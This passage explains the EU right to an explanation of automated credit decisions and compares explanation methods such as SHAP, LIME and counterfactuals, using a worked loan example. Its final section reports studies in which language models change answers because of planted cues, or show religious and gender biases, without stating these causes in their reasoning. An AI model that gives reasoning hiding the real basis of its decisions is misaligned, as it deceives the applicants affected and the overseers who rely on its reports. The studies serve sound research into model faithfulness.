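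The word "actually" gives faithfulness a legal basis. The letter that gave a fixed-term contract as the reason would fail, because it describes a principle that the lender did not apply. A general notice would also fail, because it does not say which data about this applicant went into the score. The Court did not discuss particular explanation methods, so it is still unclear how closely a post-hoc explanation has to match a complicated model.

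Handing over the algorithm is not enough either, because the Court did not regard an algorithm alone as a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. This protects people from a controller that replies with pages of mathematics. The lender in the example should still be able to send its one-line formula, provided that it adds the applicant's figures and a sentence on what they mean. If its model combined hundreds of decision trees, the lender would have to provide a different kind of explanation.

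The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the Court offered as one possibility, not a requirement. If such an explanation were enough, the lender could tell the applicant only that she needs to stay ten more months at her address, which would help with recourse but not with contesting the decision. But the lender must also tell her which data it used, including the missed payment.

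The Court sided with Selbst, Powles and Kaminski on the main point of the academic dispute. It treated the right of access as a means of using the rights in Article 22, and reasoned that people cannot contest a decision, or express a point of view on it, unless they understand it. It therefore found the right to an explanation in Article 15, without having to treat Recital 71 as binding. Wachter and colleagues were correct that the text never explicitly states such a right, but this no longer settles whether the right exists.

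The practical objection from Edwards and Veale still holds. In a dispute over 10 euros a month, CK needed a complaint, a final court ruling, an enforcement procedure and a reference to the CJEU. Even then, the CJEU did not decide her case. It interprets EU law and leaves the national court to apply it, so the dispute went back to Vienna.

### Trade secrets

Companies that calculate scores often object that an explanation would reveal how their product works. Dun & Bradstreet made this objection, and Austrian law supported it by generally excluding access when this would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion.

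If a controller considers some of the information secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's personal data, such as the records of customers the company compared the person with.

Under the European procedure, someone outside the company can examine the method, whereas the federal judge in the Houston teachers' case did not require disclosure. If the lender considered the 40-point deduction secret, an authority could rerun the formula without the missed payment, get 320, and confirm that the missed payment had changed the outcome, even if it never showed the applicant the weights.

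Her position is still weaker than this suggests. The lender can claim secrecy in one sentence, and she then has to bring a complaint and wait for a decision. The Court also left the balancing to be done case by case, so she cannot know beforehand what she will be allowed to see.

### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation only if the decision was solely automated or a court treats it that way. The two newer laws also apply to decisions that a human signs off on.

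Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Article 86 excludes the Annex's entry on critical infrastructure. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

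Article 86 would require the lender to explain the system's role, including whether the officer examined the applicant's file or confirmed a number on a screen. This is useful information that the GDPR does not expressly mention. But Article 86 gives her no right to a review, so she would have to challenge the decision under some other law. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, and the Act's recitals also suggest this.

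Unlike the GDPR, the Act also applies only to AI systems, and its recitals exclude systems that merely execute rules written by people. The loan formula would probably fall outside the Act if the lender's staff had chosen the weight of 40 points themselves, but it could fall within the Act if software had derived the weights from past loans. The applicant cannot tell from a refusal letter how the weights were set.

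Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive fits the loan best. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a human signs the decision and wherever the model's weights came from. The applicant can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights. Under the next article, a lender that refuses credit after consulting a database must tell her the result of the consultation and which database it used. This information would lead her almost directly to the namesake.

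| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects, based on the output of a high-risk AI system, that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing |
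| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| Who must answer | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
| Link to a challenge | Article 22 adds human intervention and a right to contest | None in the article itself | A review of the assessment and the decision |

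Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which is why AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, describes it as standing in the shadow of the GDPR. It matters most when a person makes the final decision and no special law applies, such as when a recruiter rejects a candidate after reading a system's ranking.

The credit directive also has gaps. It has applied since 20 November 2026, but a directive works through national law, so an applicant in a country that is late in passing that law may have trouble relying on the directive against a private lender. The directive's obligations also fall on the lender, which may have bought the score from an agency and may know little about it. In that case, the SCHUFA ruling lets the applicant ask the agency for an explanation under the GDPR.

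### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The postponement concerns Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

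Going by the wording, the right to an explanation was not postponed. Under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, everything not listed as an exception applies from 2 August 2026, and Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, is not listed. The consolidated text of Article 86 shows no amendment either. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had already given the August date before other provisions were postponed.

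But Article 86 depends on rules that the EU did postpone. It applies to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, is the rule that makes those systems high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them. The applicant could reply that the Annex itself is enough to identify the system, and that lawmakers who wanted to delay her right would have listed Article 86 among the postponed provisions. Her reply fits the text of the timetable better, although the lender's argument is serious.

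The lender could also rely on the transitional rules. Cuatrecasas describes a grace period for high-risk systems that are lawfully on the market before the new date, which lasts as long as their design does not change significantly. In the original Act, this exemption freed operators of older systems, including deployers, from the whole regulation and not just Chapter III. Read literally, it could mean that Article 86 does not apply to a lender that keeps using an old scoring model, even after 2027.

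The postponed part also includes the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, and the provider's duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret the system's output. Until December 2027, even an applicant who has the right to an explanation might not find out that she can use it, and the lender might have little to tell her. For a loan, she would do better to rely on the credit directive, but a rejected job candidate has no such alternative.

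### The proposed changes to the GDPR

A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The European Commission presented it in November 2025, and it is not yet law.

The Commission wants to rewrite the opening of Article 22. The article would list the conditions under which a controller may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The conditions would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but a controller could rely on the contract condition even if a human could have made the decision. The loan applicant could then no longer object that automating the refusal was unnecessary because the lender's officers can assess applications. She would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away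 from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The proposal doesn't change the words about "meaningful information" in Article 15, but it would make requests under that article easier to refuse. A controller could turn down a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. An applicant who wants a false entry removed clearly has a data protection purpose, but one who wants evidence to sue over her rejection might have to argue that she has one too. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* pages, concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

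Member states have been sceptical of parts of the plan. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. That draft is weak evidence of the governments' eventual position. By June they had worked through five compromise texts, the latest of which amended fourteen articles of the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026).

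The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on AI training and cookies. Negotiations can begin once the Parliament has settled its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the two institutions agree, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the CJEU has interpreted them.

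### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps strict limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Other significant decisions may be fully automated if the controller provides the safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Article 22D allows the government to add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful involvement. The British Article 15 still entitles people to meaningful information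 about the logic, but British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling without having to follow it. A loan applicant in Leeds could therefore contest her refusal, but might first have to persuade a court that "information about the decision" includes the missed payment.

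## How an explanation of one output is computed

If a lender has to tell an applicant how it used her data, but its model is too complicated to interpret directly, it needs a post-hoc explanation method. Such a method feeds the model altered versions of the applicant's file, records how the output changes, and summarizes the results in a sentence or a short list.

The loan formula is simple enough that the four methods below can be checked by hand. All four describe it correctly, but they give the applicant different reasons for the same refusal, and some of those reasons omit the missed payment that belongs to another person with the same name.

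### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for the smallest change to a person's file that would have produced a different result. Write x for the applicant's file, x′ for an altered file, f for the model and y′ for the desired output. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

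The squared term measures how far the altered file's score is from the target, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. To compute d, the authors divide the change in each feature k by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the median value, and add up the results:

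d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The division puts euros and months on the same scale. Adding absolute changes instead of squared changes favours altering only one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Even this small network had 941 weights, but each explanation was one sentence stating the exam score that would have given the student an average prediction. For the black students in their examples, the explanation also included a change of race, which revealed that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it shows only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

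With a target of 300 points, the search finds that the loan applicant would have passed with 5,000 euros more income or ten more months at her address, each of which adds 20 points. Both statements are true, and neither would lead her to the wrong record. Either change is sufficient for approval, so neither is necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce one type of sufficient reason.

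The lender's other customers determine which of the two statements she hears. Suppose the MAD is 10,000 euros for income and 25 months for time at the address. The raise then has a distance of 0.5 and the wait has a distance of 0.4, so the lender tells her to wait. At a lender where the MAD for time at the address is 15 months, the wait has a distance of 0.67, so she would hear about the raise instead, even though her file and the formula are the same.

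The search would probably overlook the missed payment. Without it she would score 320, which is 20 points above the target, and the squared term penalises that as much as a score 20 points below. She would hit the target exactly with half a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem when an early version of their search proposed fractional values for race. The distance can't be computed either. If applicants have 0.2 missed payments on average, at least four in five have none, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. A lender that notices these faults can fix both by aiming for approval instead of an exact score and by choosing another scale for missed payments.

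Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people check their data for errors, and recommended giving several different ones. That would help this applicant if one mentioned the missed payment.

### Shapley attributions

A *feature attribution* is a number for each input that measures how much it moved the output relative to a chosen comparison. Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known method, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

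The calculation starts from a reference file, such as that of an average applicant. It replaces the reference values with the real applicant's values one feature at a time and records how much the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. For feature i this gives

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

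Here n is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The averaging matters when features interact. Suppose the lender deducted an extra 20 points from anyone who had both a missed payment and less than a year at their current address. If the calculation starts from a reference file with neither feature, whichever of the two is added later triggers the full 20-point deduction. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each is assigned 10 points of the deduction on average.

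The actual loan formula has no such interactions, so the order doesn't matter, and each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. The table compares her with an average applicant, who scores 422, and with a barely approved one, who scores 300.

| Feature (weight) | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Barely approved applicant | Attribution |
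|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands (4) | 30 | 35 | −20 | 29 | +4 |
| Debt-to-income percentage (−3) | 40 | 30 | −30 | 42 | +6 |
| Missed payments (−40) | 1 | 0.2 | −32 | 0 | −40 |
| Months at address (2) | 10 | 40 | −60 | 5 | +10 |
| Score or total | 280 | 422 | −142 | 300 | −20 |

Both sets of attributions are exact, since 422 − 142 and 300 − 20 both equal 280, but the main reason differs. A letter based on the comparison with the average applicant would say that she has not lived at her address for long enough. A letter based on the comparison with the barely approved applicant would cite the missed payment, because everything else in her file is slightly better than in his. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the official commentary on American credit rules accepts either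 comparison.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions has three desirable properties: the attributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose effect grows never gets a smaller attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this theorem applies only after somebody has fixed the function v, which includes the choice of reference. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that SHAP gives the one correct answer, though practitioners sometimes read it that way. For example, a person with an income of 40,000 euros, a debt ratio of 40%, one missed payment and a brand-new address would also score exactly 300, but with that person as the reference, the applicant's missed payment contributes nothing.

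Still, both columns of the table contain the missed payment, so she will see it unless the lender shortens the list to its top entry. A lender with four features can send all four attributions, but one with several hundred has to leave some out. Its attributions may also be less exact, because the number of sets S doubles with every added feature. The loan formula has 16 sets, and a model with 20 features has more than a million. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model.

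### Local lines and sufficient rules

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It creates, say, 5,000 altered copies of the applicant's file and gets the model's output for each. It then fits a straight-line formula g to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble her most. In symbols, it minimises

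Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the altered copies. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as a copy's distance D from the real file grows, and Ω penalises complicated explanations, for instance by ruling out more than ten features.

LIME can expose a bad model. In the LIME paper, a text classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject.

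For the loan score, LIME would recover the formula's own weights of 4, −3, −40 and 2. These are correct, but they are the same for every applicant, and they show how one more euro or month would change the score, not how she got to 280. The result also depends on σ, the width of the neighbourhood. If the lender gives LIME only the "approve" or "refuse" decisions, and σ is so small that every copy of her file is refused, every weight is zero. The weights become nonzero once the neighbourhood is wide enough to include approvals.

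Readers of a LIME explanation cannot tell how far from the case the line still holds. To fix this weakness in their own method, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed *Anchors*, which looks for a rule that is enough to settle the output. A rule A that fits the applicant's file is an anchor if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

This means that at least a share τ of the altered files satisfying the rule get the same result as hers. The authors set τ to 0.95 and preferred rules that cover many cases. The search starts with an empty rule, estimates from samples which added condition would make the result most predictable, adds that condition, and repeats until the rule meets the threshold. For a model of 400 decision trees trained on loans from the Lending Club website, a credit score of 649 or less was enough on its own for the model to predict a bad loan.

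The loan applicant's anchor would be longer. Suppose the rule fixes her income, debt ratio and time at the address, and draws missed payments from other applicants. At least four in five of the altered files then have no missed payments and score 320, so the rule correctly predicts a refusal at most 20% of the time. The rule that fixes everything except her income also fails if many applicants earn 35,000 euros or more, because that income would raise her score to 300. The search would probably end with all four conditions, a rule that includes the missed payment but only restates her file. Ribeiro and colleagues expected long rules for cases close to the boundary.

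### Measuring faithfulness

The most direct measure of faithfulness is *local fit*, which is how closely the explanation reproduces the model's outputs for files similar to the applicant's. For LIME, this is the weighted squared error in the formula above, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing it to users. For the loan score, the error is zero.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) uses several further measures. An explanation meets *necessity* if it names only inputs that influence the output, and *sufficiency* if it names all of them. The letter that cited the applicant's fixed-term contract fails on necessity. A letter that mentions only her ten months at the address passes on necessity but fails on sufficiency. *Stability* means that similar files get similar explanations. It is worth little by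 itself, since a lender that wrote "your credit profile" to everybody would have perfect stability.

The table gives their ratings, from 1 (the method lacks the property) to 5 (the method fully has it). DiCE is a tool that produces several different counterfactuals.

| Method | Necessity | Sufficiency | Stability | Few features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
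| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

These scores are expert judgements, not measurements. ChatGPT supplied initial estimates, and the authors checked them against the literature and changed every one. The scores are meaningful only relative to the ten methods rated. LIME, Anchors and DiCE get a 1 for stability because they rely on random samples or random starting points, so two runs on the same file can give an applicant different explanations.

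From these ratings, Sovrano and colleagues conclude that SHAP best fits the explanations required by Article 86 of the AI Act. The loan example is a reason for caution, because SHAP received its 5s for exact values and both columns of attributions in that example are exact. A letter based on either column would pass a test of faithfulness, even though only one column puts the missed payment first.

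Operators can also test an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that the obvious way of reading LIME's output in the study's software reversed the sign of every weight. A lender with the same bug would tell applicants that their missed payments had helped them. The study added an automatic test that runs LIME on a model whose output always rises with one particular feature and checks that LIME gives that feature a positive weight.

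### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about a single prediction. One described two explanations of the same loan denial, in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other. Nearly all the data scientists considered the raw numbers incomparable between methods and instead looked at which features came top, in what order and with which sign.

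The researchers turned these habits into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both explanations, and *sign agreement* only if it has the same direction in both. The two sets of loan attributions come from one method, but how well they agree depends heavily on the measure. With k = 2, feature agreement is 100% because both sets have time at address and missed payments as their top two features. Rank agreement is zero because the order is reversed, and sign agreement is 50% because her time at the address counts against her in one set and for her in the other. The correlation between the two full rankings is 0.8, which suggests close agreement, but letters based on the two sets would lead her to take different steps.

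Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on the defendant data, which had seven, and disagreement tended to grow with the complexity of the model. Explanations may therefore be least consistent for complex models, which need them most.

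In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more often. However, two methods can agree and still leave out the entry that matters.

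Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because one of them is wrong. LIME estimates a slope, SHAP estimates a difference from a reference, and a counterfactual measures a distance to approval. An applicant who asks "why?" has not said which of these she wants, so the lender chooses for her.

### The lender's choices

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that must hold for a short list of features to help the person who receives it. These assumptions usually go unstated in explanation methods.

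One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world. The lender told the applicant that 5,000 euros more income would bring her score to 300, which is true if nothing else changes. But if her income rose to 35,000 euros and her repayments stayed the same, her debt-to-income ratio would fall from 40% to about 34%, which would add another 17 points. A raise of about 2,600 euros would therefore be enough to reach 300. If she had to move for the better-paid job, however, she would lose the 20 points she gets for ten months at her address, and even with the full 5,000-euro raise her score would be 297.

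Explanations also assume that the data can show how features compare, as when the lender uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) to decide whether a raise or a wait is the smaller change. For the applicant, the size of a change depends on how much money, time and effort it would take, which the lender doesn't know. Explanations further assume that the decision is unconnected to the rest of a person's life, although few people would turn down a better job to protect their length of employment. Finally, they assume that the model stays the same, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that there are only two outcomes. A lender that retrains its model every six months cannot know whether ten more months at the address will still be enough. It may also approve her at a high interest rate when she needed to know how to get a low one.

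Barocas and colleagues note that researchers have tried to avoid useless advice by suggesting only changes that people can make. This restriction is sensible for recourse, but it would remove the missed payment from the loan explanation, because the applicant can no longer change it.

The lender could offer a longer list or let applicants try out changes themselves, but according to Barocas and colleagues, each additional answer reveals more of the model. The loan formula has four weights and a constant, so someone could work out the whole formula from five well-chosen files and their scores. As long as the lender discloses only part of the formula, it chooses which part and can do so in its own interest.

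*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) takes this argument further. When everyone wants the same thing, as when developers look for a fault in their own model, an ambiguous explanation is still useful. In a dispute over a refused loan, however, the bank can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and even the model, and several combinations of these will look reasonable. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data. Fewer than half of those that worked for a model made of decision trees also worked for a simpler statistical model that had reached the same decision. In breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

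Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output, so nobody can show that a bank picked the wrong one. Other researchers have shown that a deployer can also make explanations hide the real basis for a model's outputs. To check whether the explanations matched the model at all, an examiner would need permission to run the model on files of her choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that permission should ignore the explanations and test the model directly.

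Their argument is strong against open questions such as "why did you refuse me?" but weaker against precise ones. If the applicant asks what her score would be without the missed payment, the answer is 320, whatever reference, distance or neighbourhood the lender prefers. The same holds for a model with a million weights, if the lender runs the version it used at the time. She can ask this only if she knows that the entry exists, so a complete list of inputs may be more useful to her than any of the four methods. The methods could still help her decide which of several hundred entries to check first. They cannot by themselves establish that the decision was wrong, as Freiesleben and colleagues prove for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors.

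### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can read, such as short lists of rules or point systems like the loan formula, instead of using opaque models and then trying to explain them. A reviewer can see every weight in a readable model and does not have to trust a summary.

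The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Recent comparisons mostly find a small loss, though not always:

- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compares an opaque model with a readable one that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Given one positive and one negative case, the opaque model ranked them correctly 91.7% of the time and the readable model 90.0%.
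- *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies a large pretrained model so that each prediction becomes a weighted average of past cases with visible weights. Across 55 datasets its accuracy was within 0.2% of the original's.
- *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network built for interpretability, matched XGBoost, a popular model made of many decision trees, on two datasets and came slightly below it on three.
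- *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests readable rules for allocating donated kidneys. The rules settled 93.5% of the cases, but the average cost of the decisions was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost. Nearly all of the extra cost came from the less certain cases.

These studies use "readable" to mean different things. A weighted average of past cases would show the applicant which earlier borrowers she resembled, but those are other people's records, and the list would not identify the missed payment. A formula with hundreds of terms is also hard to follow, even if each term is simple. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which evaluates 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, finds that the methods designed to produce the sparsest (shortest) models take significantly longer to train.

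The study that measured the gap between 91.7% and 90.0% reaches the opposite conclusion from Rudin's. In its tests, explanations of the opaque model preserved most of what the readable model would have shown, so it favours keeping the more accurate model and explaining it afterwards. But it measured how well outcomes can be predicted from the explanations across a whole dataset, which does not cover a lender that would rather not draw attention to a mistake in one file. For a loan, where the two sides' interests conflict and the model uses a few dozen numbers about each person, losing one or two percentage points seems reasonable in exchange for a formula that the applicant and a court can recalculate. In the kidney study the loss was larger, and a worse decision can deprive a patient of a transplant, so the balance may be different there.

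Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to leave less room for manipulation, although they knew of no research that had tested this with opposing parties. But Ribeiro and colleagues observed in *Anchors* that almost no readable system of rules suits text or images, because they have far too many possible features. A lender can replace its scoring model with a point system, but an employer that uses a language model to assess application letters has no comparable substitute.

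## Explanations from language models and from their internal computation

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that is told to read each file, approve or refuse the loan, and draft the letter. The applicant now gets an explanation in full sentences and can ask for a simpler one. But the model could have written an equally fluent letter for the opposite decision, so fluency is no evidence that the letter gives the real reasons.

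Most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. A model can also justify its answer afterward, as it does when it drafts the refusal letter. Both are *stated reasoning*, but only the steps written before the answer can have influenced the decision, because a language model writes piece by piece and uses everything it has already written as input. A *mechanistic trace* records or reconstructs the internal computation that led to the output. Researchers derive it from the numbers inside the model, so it does not depend on what the model writes about itself.

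A language model's answer may not depend on the reasoning steps it writes first. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the prompt should affect the written reasoning, which should then affect the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, something in the prompt also affects the answer directly and never appears in the text. If the lender kept its formula and used a language model only to explain the scores, the explanations would have no influence on the scores. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about any system that does not itself reason in text.

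### Planting a cue

Nobody knows all the causes of a language model's answer, so researchers plant one and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows the standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence attributing that answer to a Stanford professor.
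3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they put the correct option in the same position in every example question in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the order.

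*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models trained to reason at length by adding six types of cue to questions from two standard test collections, MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete.

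Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which a cue had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them, with a range from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of cue made a large difference:

| What the cue told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
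| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The cues at the top of the table resemble things a loan file might contain. For example, if a note in the file showed that the same system had refused the applicant last year, the model might refuse her again because of the note but mention only her debts in its explanation.

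These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's, probably in part because Young's cues were more explicit. Judging the responses in Young's study a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. If a lender advertised its model as "90% faithful", nobody could interpret the claim without knowing which cues were used and how the responses were judged. Barez and colleagues add that even a high rate does not show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful, because the test checks only the planted cue.

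Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is what users normally see. In a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The refusal letter corresponds to the final answer, so an applicant who receives only the letter may miss a factor mentioned in the reasoning.

How the information reaches the model also matters. A lender's system would probably fetch the payment history from the credit register through a software tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them hints about a user's opinions, either in the user's message or in data returned by a tool, and checking whether their reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those opinions. All 15 models recorded this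 less often when the same text came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the opinion from raw emails or notes. A missed payment differs from a user's opinions, so the gap may not be the same size for loan decisions.

### Loan decisions with unstated factors

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on tasks closer to credit decisions than exam questions are. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, made decisions on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

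A language model, rather than the researchers, chose the cues by reading a few applications and proposing attributes that might matter. For each attribute, the software produced two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that attribute, and compared the decisions. It flagged the attribute if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount but the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different outcomes.

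One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one because of the debt-to-income ratio but approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either explanation. Across the full set, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions without citing gender, and some favoured fluent English or a formal tone. The unstated effects on loans ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

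Schauer's argument about giving reasons implies that a lender that refuses one person over a debt ratio should explain why it accepts the same ratio from another. People can see this inconsistency in the language model's decisions only by comparing them. The loan applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, so a letter citing her debts as the reason would look plausible, and she would have no other applicant's decision to compare it with.

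An average shift of a few points does not show that the attribute affected the decision on a particular applicant. Some of the flagged attributes may also be legitimate grounds for a decision, and some altered applications may have differed in unintended ways, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes. Whether a model mentions an attribute also does not show whether the attribute affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic details in loan files and called them irrelevant to underwriting. Arcuschin and colleagues counted such dismissals as mentions, so their method would not flag the attribute even if it had affected the decision.

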